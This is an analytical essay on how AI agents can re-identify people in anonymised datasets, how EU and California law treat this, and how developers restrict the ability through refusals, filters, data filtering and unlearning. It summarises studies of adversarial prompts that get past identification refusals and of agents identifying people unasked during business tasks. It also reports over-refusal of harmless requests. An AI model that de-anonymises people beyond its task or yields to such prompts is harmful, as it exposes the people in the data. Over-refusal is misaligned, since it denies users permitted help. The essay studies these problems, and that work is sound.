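In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people whose names were never published. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. Li found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, then used an agent to search for that work. The agent linked six of the interviews to specific publications, and Li confirmed the matches by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

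The six are a quarter of the interviews Li tried but only 5% of the scientists. A match to a doctoral thesis identifies one person, but a match to a joint paper only narrows the search to its authors. In a seventh case, the project still seemed to be under review, and the agent found earlier papers by what looked like the same group. That scientist may become identifiable once the journal publishes the paper, even though the interview stays the same.

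Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent may give Anthropic a legal ground for publishing the interviews, but it doesn't make them anonymous. A company that downloads them and can identify the scientists needs its own legal ground.

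Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the same interviews and believe they got nine right and two wrong. They had to judge the matches themselves, so neither study's count can be fully confirmed.

### Film ratings and old search logs

In 2006 Netflix released customers' film ratings without names for a programming contest, the Netflix Prize. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later showed that a few ratings known from elsewhere could be enough to find someone's full record. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the attack with agents that had no access to the web. The researchers took two to eight ratings from the record of each of 1,000 randomly chosen customers and added errors to the stars and dates. The agent then had to find the record the ratings came from. The researchers repeated this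 with three samples of customers. The table gives the share of records found.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

In the study's main result, GPT-5 scored 79.2% with two ratings, against 56.0% for the classical method. But the classical method tolerated date errors of only up to 14 days, although the researchers had shifted the dates by up to 21. With a tolerance of 21 days it scored 60.2%, which is the fairer comparison. Claude 4.5 scored lower than both, and its results varied widely between samples.

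With four or more ratings, the classical method was nearly as good as the agents. Experts could re-identify people in tables like this one long before language models existed. The agents needed only general instructions in ordinary language, so people without that expertise can now try it too. But Netflix's real release covered about 480,000 customers, and two ratings would identify far fewer people among so many.

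Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories from a file that the internet company AOL released in 2006. It named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. The researchers had chosen histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up, so the one-in-four result can't be applied to AOL users in general.

### Identification that nobody requested

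In all these experiments, someone set out to identify people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people when the user wants something else. They created pairs of tables, each listing ten fictitious people, with exactly one person appearing in both. One table might list a shop's customers and their purchases, and the other might list unnamed reviewers. The tables shared some details, such as how often a person asked for refunds, but no name or number that would link them directly.

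The researchers tested three kinds of request on the same pairs of tables. In the harmless version, the user asked a business question, such as whether people who write more reviews also spend more. In the second, the user asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and in the third, to find a particular customer among the reviewers. The results table shows how often each model picked out the right person, averaged over 60 pairs of tables.

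| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Matching people across the two tables was usually unnecessary for the business questions, since GPT-5 completed 87% of the harmless tasks and rarely identified anyone. Claude 4.5 completed 97%, so looking more closely may have helped it a little. The questions may still have encouraged matching, because the researchers kept only those that needed both tables, and matching people is the most direct way to compare reviewers' activity with their spending. An instruction to protect privacy made identification rare in all three models but somewhat reduced the number of tasks completed.

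The test shows that the user's request is a poor guide to whether an agent will identify someone. It can't show how often agents identify real people by accident, because it is much easier than real life, where tables have thousands of rows and many people resemble each other.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain buys anonymous product reviews and asks an agent whether the reviewers are loyal customers. The agent answers, and adds that the reviewer who described her panic attacks is probably customer 2847, whose name and address the chain has on file. The developer had truthfully declared that it was building a general assistant, and the pharmacy had truthfully declared that it was doing market research. A regulator who read every document would find no plan to identify anyone, even when applying California's test of what a business intends.

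Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule for later uses would not help if the review site had collected the reviews for market research, because the pharmacy used them for that purpose. A foreseeability rule would work better, since developers can now read that their agents may re-identify people. Recital 26 also covers the case, because its test is which means of identification the pharmacy is likely to use, and the pharmacy has just used one. The pharmacy's promise never to re-identify reviewers is less reliable if its software may do so unasked.

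The pharmacy now holds health data about a named customer without having sought it. EU governments have discussed an exception that might apply. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), an April draft would allow "incidental and residual" processing of sensitive data in developing and operating AI, if the controller did not initially intend it. The draft required safeguards, and a named customer's panic attacks probably wouldn't count as residual if the pharmacy kept the answer. But the exception would again make the controller's intent matter, even though the customer is exposed whatever the pharmacy intended.

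### The model, the search tool or the data

In two of the experiments, the models contributed a great deal to re-identifying people, although a developer might say that its model only reasons and that the search engine or the published data does the identifying. The agents in the Netflix test had no web access, so their ability came from the model, the software it could run and the two sets of ratings. In the LinkedIn test, a search for similar profiles found only 4.4% of people at 99% precision, and adding models that compared the candidates raised this to 45.1%. When an agent searches the open web, however, Lermen and colleagues can't separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's.

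How much the data reveal about a person matters just as much. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match Reddit users' posts in one film forum with their posts in others. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 masked conversations with ChatGPT, and it identified one person, a member of their own research group. Most of the conversations contained too little information to narrow the search to an individual.

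The models may have memorised some of the forum posts in training, but that can't explain all of their results. In the LinkedIn test, letting the same model reason for longer raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision.

The ability to re-identify someone therefore depends on the combination of a model, a dataset and other available information. The captioning company's file endangers the user with the guide dog only if her choir has put its members' names online and someone has an agent that can connect the two. Testing only the model or examining only the file would miss this. Recital 26 suits the problem well because it covers all the likely means together and applies whether or not the model itself contains personal data.

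### Identifiable to whom?

One holder of a file can sometimes easily re-identify the people in it when another holder can't. The Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with names replaced by codes that only the SRB could link back to them. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, decided in their favour, but a lower court annulled that decision in 2023.

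The Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside and sent the case back. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises its reasoning:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were information about their authors.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may be personal for the SRB but not for a recipient who cannot identify the authors.
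- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects them. The SRB could identify the authors, so it should have told them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not.

The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but courts interpret that law and the GDPR the same way, according to the judgment on the legal database Lexploria.

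AI agents make the ruling less useful to companies that receive coded data. According to Skadden's *In a Landmark Decision, EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not* (2025), the data remain personal if the recipient has the means to re-identify people or could obtain them, for example through other datasets. Almost any firm can now get an agent that searches the web. If a shareholder writes that he put his redundancy pay into the bank's shares after thirty years at its branch in Burgos, a consulting firm may be able to identify him without the SRB's codes.

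The remaining differences between holders would then come mainly from contracts, laws and internal controls. The European Commission, in a passage reproduced in the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), cites a rule that forbids users of the EU's planned health data system from re-identifying people. Under *Breyer*, such a ban can help make data anonymous for those who must obey it. That is reasonable for a hospital researcher who would lose access for breaking the rule, but less so if her AI agent might identify a patient while answering a harmless question, because she could then break the ban without meaning to.

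Publication is different because the holder can't choose who reads the data. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that data can be personal for a company that makes them available if the recipients have the means to identify people. If the captioning company published its users' questions, it would therefore have to consider whether any reader with an agent could identify people from them.

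### The proposed new definition

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The captioning company could then have published its question file, arguing that the file was anonymous because the company had no wish to identify anyone.

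That argument shows a weakness in the proposal. Once every company can afford an agent, what a company is "reasonably likely" to do depends largely on what it wants to do, so its intent would help decide whether the law protected the people in the file.

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change. White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states left the change out of their October 2026 position. The April draft had instead proposed an Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that this lets the body that enforces the law decide its scope. The criticism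 has some merit, but the Commission's alternative would have let each data holder make the initial judgement about its own ability to identify people.

Members of the European Parliament proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations after a split in its largest group, the EPP. The current definition and Recital 26 therefore still apply.

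### Who must reassess old data, and how often?

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying and for being able to prove it, but sets no interval for checking whether anonymous data are still anonymous. A holder of anonymous data has no duties under the GDPR, not even a duty to retest them, until the data become personal. The holder may not learn that this has happened unless it tests.

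Birch, the company that avoided checking for face matching, would gain less from ignorance here than under California's rule. Whether people are identifiable is an objective question, so a company can be in breach even if it never checked. But Birch would still have no report for a regulator to find.

Each company that receives a copy of a dataset must also judge whether it could re-identify people with its own tools. A publisher must consider what any reader could do with the data. AOL withdrew its search logs within days of releasing them in 2006, but copies survived, and Ko and colleagues could still use them to identify people twenty years later. A publisher that discovers the problem can stop distributing the data and warn known recipients, but it can't recall every copy.

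It makes sense to reassess a dataset whenever its holder shares it with someone new, connects an agent to it or learns that related records have appeared online. A fixed interval would be simpler but often wrong, because a locked archive may need little attention, while interviews about unpublished research become riskier with every paper that appears. An annual check could also cover changes in the models themselves. The studies here relied largely on models from 2025, so their results may already understate what agents can do.

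The captioning company could run this check without learning any names. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's history into two parts and tested whether a system could match them, and the company could do the same with its users' questions. A high success rate would be a warning, though it might overstate the risk, because two parts of one history resemble each other more than a user's questions resemble a web page. A low rate would not prove the file safe, because one mention of a rare illness can identify someone whose other questions are ordinary.

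Small archives can't repeat such tests for every new model. A regulator could instead test common kinds of data, such as interview transcripts and search histories, and publish the results. If an archive's data turn out to be personal, the archive doesn't have to work out who everyone is to write to them, because under Article 11 of the GDPR a controller need not identify people solely to comply with the regulation.

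A cheaper option for the captioning company is to count which kinds of question the model answers badly, then keep the counts and delete the questions.

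## Can developers withhold an ability that a model has?

The captioning company can quickly delete its users' questions, but not its model's ability to match faces, because no separate part of the model compares faces. The company can instead restrict the model's answers, change the training data for the next model, or retrain the finished one to unlearn face matching. People who post photographs can also alter them first so that models infer the wrong location.

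### Refusals, instructions and filters

Developers restrict a model's output in three main ways:

- A **trained refusal** comes from extra training after the general training. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, pairs each with a short refusal and trains the model on the pairs. The refusal is then part of the model's parameters.
- A **system instruction** is text that the operator places before every conversation. It needs no training, and the operator can change it in minutes. The instructions that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 told the model to respond as if it were "completely face blind", though it could discuss a person whom the user had named.
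- A **filter** is separate software that checks what goes into a model or comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes two layers of filters around an image generator. Classifiers can reject a request before it reaches the generator, and a second model then checks the text and pictures going in and the picture coming out.

None of these removes the underlying ability, but a filter can still work very well if it has something exact to compare the output with. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an unintended ability of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. In testing, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI limited the model to a few preset voices and added a filter that cuts off speech that doesn't match the chosen voice. In internal tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation, and about one in 25 of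 its alarms in English was false.

Names are harder to filter than voices. If the captioning model writes "Anna is waving", a filter can detect the name but cannot determine whether the model recognized Anna's face or read her name badge. Blocking every name would stop the model from reading badges to blind users.

### How often models refuse

Before releasing GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI trained it to refuse when a user asked who was in a picture, or whether two pictures showed the same person. A shop checking for banned customers would ask the second question. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests with photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and the company's own employees. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reduced its accuracy at identifying people to 0%.

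GPT-4V could probably still recognise people despite scoring 0%. OpenAI measured accuracy by asking models to choose among five answers, so a model that recognised nobody and guessed would be right about 20% of the time. A score of zero suggests that the model declined to choose.

GPT-4o's rule for voices was more complicated. The model had to refuse to identify a speaker by voice but still recognise famous quotations. If a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", it could answer that the words were Abraham Lincoln's. OpenAI found that correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers to permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%. The released model still failed on 17% of the questions it should have answered.

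These tests used ordinary requests. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) also reports results for requests written to get round the refusals. On ordinary requests to identify people, both models and the older o1 scored 100%. On the adversarial ones, o3 scored 95%, o4-mini 88% and o1 77%.

A 95% score may still not deter someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse one wording every time and answer another, but a single average still overstates the protection against repeated attempts. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that specially written prompts could raise models' answer rate on location questions to 100%.

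Some of OpenAI's tests now include persistent attackers, which adjust their requests to the model's replies. In these tests, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models. It also resisted a fixed set of adversarial prompts well, but these concerned biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the results are little evidence of how reliably it would refuse to name a stranger. A regulator concerned about facial recognition would need a separate score for requests to identify people, preferably over repeated attempts.

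### What refusals cost

OpenAI tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and low-vision people. By September 2023 the trial had 16,000 users, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI reports that testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of their own faces and those of people they met or came across in social media posts, information that sighted people can get by looking.

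At one point the app stopped describing people and blurred their faces, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Blurring faces before the model receives the picture is stronger than having the model refuse, because users can't recover a face by rewording the question. But blurring also hides whether a friend is smiling, and the model might still recognise the friend by hair or clothes. OpenAI later planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and wrote that it hoped one day to let blind people identify others.

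OpenAI also asked whether visually impaired users should get special treatment. To exempt them from a refusal, the operator would have to check who is blind, which means collecting health data about its users. Sighted people could also lie to get the exemption. The captioning company could do better by naming only friends who had agreed to let it store a record of their faces. A blind customer could then find them in a picture, but nobody could use the service to name a stranger.

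Refusals can also block requests that have little to do with identity. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 with Vision prompts involving people*, a developer describes asking the model to choose photographs of "the person with grey hair and glasses" from a set. The model replied that it could not help with requests involving real people. This is a single anecdote about an early model, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

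Journalists and investigators may have an excellent reason to identify someone but no way of proving it to a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, made no exception for a "good cause" in its rules on restricted content, even for research that seemed legitimate. If such a rule were applied to face identification, a model would refuse a reporter investigating a massacre just as it would refuse a stalker. For illegal activities, the 2025 text also instructed the model never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, which is sensible because anyone can invent a good purpose.

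The 2025 rules allowed a model to rearrange personal information that the user had supplied, for example by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that this adds little risk because the user already has the information. This reasoning works for a single list but is weaker when an agent compares a customer list with anonymous reviews, because it may find an identity that neither contained. OpenAI has since replaced these rules with a version organised around five values, which it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

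### Naming the country but not the street

A model can also give a less precise answer instead of refusing. GPT-4o would not judge how intelligent a speaker was, but it could say that someone sounded British. A chat service could name the country in a holiday photograph but not the street.

To enforce such a limit, the operator has to recognise when an answer is too precise. For *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024), Mendes, Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where a photograph was taken, and labelled how precisely each reply revealed the location. They then had other models judge when a conversation had revealed too much. For countries and cities, general models with suitable instructions did about as well as specially trained ones. Finer details, such as the name of a restaurant, seemed to require special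 training, so the answers that would help a stalker most are also the hardest to police.

A graded answer also works badly if the model must report the clues themselves. The captioning model reads signs aloud for blind users. If it reads out the name of a bakery, anyone can look it up on a map, even though the model never mentioned a street. The company could prevent this only by removing one of its product's main functions. A chat service that works out a location from roof tiles and road markings can withhold more, because most of its users couldn't interpret those clues themselves.

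A model can sometimes give less specific answers about faces, too. "A woman of about thirty, smiling" is useful to a blind user and doesn't name anyone. But the shop needs only a yes or no on whether two pictures show the same person, and no vaguer answer would be both safe and useful.

### Leaving names and faces out of the training data

Removing people's names from training captions has the largest measured effect on whether a model can name them. The models that Hintersdorf and colleagues trained recognised nearly all the celebrities who were named in many captions, but almost none of those whose names were left out. Hiding faces in the training pictures barely reduces general performance, but its effect on face matching is still largely unmeasured.

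Removing names leaves the model with less information about public life. It couldn't identify a portrait of Alan Turing for a student, an example OpenAI used when asking whether models should identify public figures. A developer could keep the names of historical figures and politicians, but it would need a list of who counts as public, and that list would change as people enter and leave public life. Someone who was briefly in the news ten years ago may reasonably expect models not to identify her face.

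OpenAI also filters by source. *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes excluding websites that mainly aggregate personal or sensitive information. That removes some of the most obvious links between people and their details, but it leaves sources such as a local newspaper that names everyone in a photograph of a school play. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI argued that most of the effective safeguards come after general training, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. This seems too pessimistic about filtering names in captions, given the experiment with the celebrities, but it is right about comparing strangers, because no particular caption teaches a model to do that.

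Filtering may also last longer than other safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training text of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million words and word fragments, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

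The same weakness would matter more for faces. A captioning model that never learned anyone's name can still compare a stranger's face with a labelled photograph from a search tool. The shop supplies its own labelled photographs, so removing names from the training data would hardly affect it.

### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses some knowledge or ability. A common method is to train the model further, penalising it for right answers on the unwanted subject and rewarding it for keeping its other answers unchanged. This takes much less computation than training a new model from scratch.

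Developers can most easily withhold an ability when it concerns named individuals. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023), Hintersdorf and colleagues altered CLIP, the model that could name celebrities, so that it treated a chosen person's name like the words "a person". The training took a few minutes. A developer could use this method when someone asks to be removed from a model. It couldn't easily do so for everyone in a billion web photographs, because it would first have to compile a list of their names or faces, which would itself be a privacy risk.

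In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues taught vision-language models the faces and personal details of fictitious people, then tried to make the models forget them using four unlearning methods. They report that all four had limited success, and that better forgetting made the models considerably less useful.

Models can also regain knowledge they appear to have forgotten. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained language models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts, so the unlearning methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach rather than removing it.

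These experiments concern facts, such as who someone is. Face verification is a skill, so there is no list of facts to erase. It probably also relies on much of the same processing as abilities the captioning company wants to keep, such as noticing that a friend has grown a beard. If the company penalised the model for telling faces apart, its descriptions might get worse.

The difference between hiding an ability and removing it matters most for open-weight models. Filters and system instructions run on the operator's computers and aren't included when someone downloads the parameters. Trained refusals are included, but users can remove them with further training. If the captioning company publishes its model, the only safeguards likely to last are its changes to the training data and any unlearning that survives retraining.

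### Altering the photograph

Refusals protect people only from users of the service that refuses. A stalker can take the same photograph to another model. People can avoid depending on any developer by altering a photograph before they post it.

*GeoCloak* describes a system that does this in a repeated cycle:

1. A model lists the clues in the photograph and guesses the location.
2. A second model chooses a clue that reveals a lot for its size and edits it. It might change the words on a street sign, replace a postbox with one from a neighbouring country or erase an object.
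3. If the remaining clues are too large to edit, such as the style of the buildings, the system adds slight noise to the pixels, calculated to mislead models.
4. Software checks that the main objects are unchanged and that the picture still looks similar. If not, the system undoes the edit and tries another.
5. The cycle ends when the first model can no longer name the right country, or after 20 rounds.

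The researchers tested GeoCloak on photographs from four collections, leaving out those dominated by a world-famous landmark because people who post such pictures usually don't mind revealing where they were. Across 11 combinations of models and methods, GeoCloak reduced the share of photographs placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%. Two earlier defences, which only add noise, reduced it to 24.5% and 19.7%. People rated the quality of GeoCloak's pictures at 4.43 out of 5, compared with 2.63 and 2.53 for the earlier defences.

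Wang and colleagues alter the whole picture more subtly. Their system converts a photograph into a compressed numerical form and reconstructs it with an image generator, making small changes that lead GeoCLIP, a model built for geolocation, to misjudge the location. Five commercial models then placed fewer than 5% of the altered photographs within 1 km, and their guesses were more than 2,500 km off. These figures can't be compared directly with GeoCloak's, because a guess in the right city may still miss by several kilometres.

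Hiding the country takes more visible changes. Wang and colleagues offer an optional step that replaces the parts of a picture that reveal its location, which reduced accuracy to 20% for countries and 0% for regions. The person posting can therefore choose how much to reveal, such as showing that she is in Portugal but hiding the town.

GeoCloak takes a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photograph, which is reasonable for a picture of the user's front door but not for 200 holiday photographs. Users must also tell the system where they took the picture so that it can check whether the disguise works. If GeoCloak uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model receives both the photograph and the location. Users can avoid this by running open-weight models themselves, if they have the equipment and skill.

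The edits can also mislead people who aren't trying to find her. A blind reader who uses the captioning model on her post may hear the wrong words for a street sign. A journalist checking whether a photograph of a protest is genuine could take a replaced shopfront as evidence of a hoax. The edits also don't protect pictures that she posted years ago or that a friend posts tomorrow. An altered picture stays online while models improve, so edits that mislead today's models may fail in two years.

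### What a regulator could require and check

Regulators could turn most of these measures into legal requirements, but they would need different kinds of access to check them.

| Measure | Possible requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A maximum failure rate, counted over repeated attempts | Send test requests to the service |
| System instruction or filter | Keep it in place and record every change | Test the finished service again after each change |
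| Graded answers | Reveal nothing more precise than a city | Ask follow-up questions about photographs with known locations |
| Filtered training data | Remove private people's names from captions | Search samples of the stored data |
| Unlearning | A loss of ability that survives retraining | Obtain the parameters, retrain the model and test it |
| Altered photographs | Platforms must offer the option before posting | Run current models on altered pictures |

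A regulator can use an ordinary account to check whether a model refuses a request, but the result may be out of date after the next update. Data filtering is harder to inspect but much more stable, because a developer can't put the names back without further training. To check unlearning, the regulator would need staff who can train models, which few data protection authorities have.

The stated-intent view depends least on whether developers can successfully withhold an ability. Under California's rule, a captioning company that trains its model to refuse face comparisons has good evidence that it doesn't plan to permit them, even if users sometimes succeed. On the later-use view, an operator's refusals and filters can stop some forbidden uses as they occur, but they can't distinguish two users who ask the same thing for different reasons, and they don't apply to a downloaded model.

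The foreseeability view depends heavily on these measures, because under it developers are excused if they have effectively ruled a use out. Whether refusing 95% of adversarial requests counts as effective is a matter of judgment. That rate might be enough if a service suspends users after a few attempts, but not if it allows unlimited tries. CNIL's examples of exclusions by design are technical limits on what a system can do, which suggests that a refusal users can get around with the right prompts would not qualify.

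On the capability view, a reliable filter could be enough to comply with a law that applies to the finished system, as California's definition of personal information does. If a law applied to the model itself, the company would have to remove the ability from the model. Retraining the model without private people's names could largely remove its ability to name them. No method has yet been shown to remove the ability to compare two strangers' faces while leaving the model's descriptions intact.
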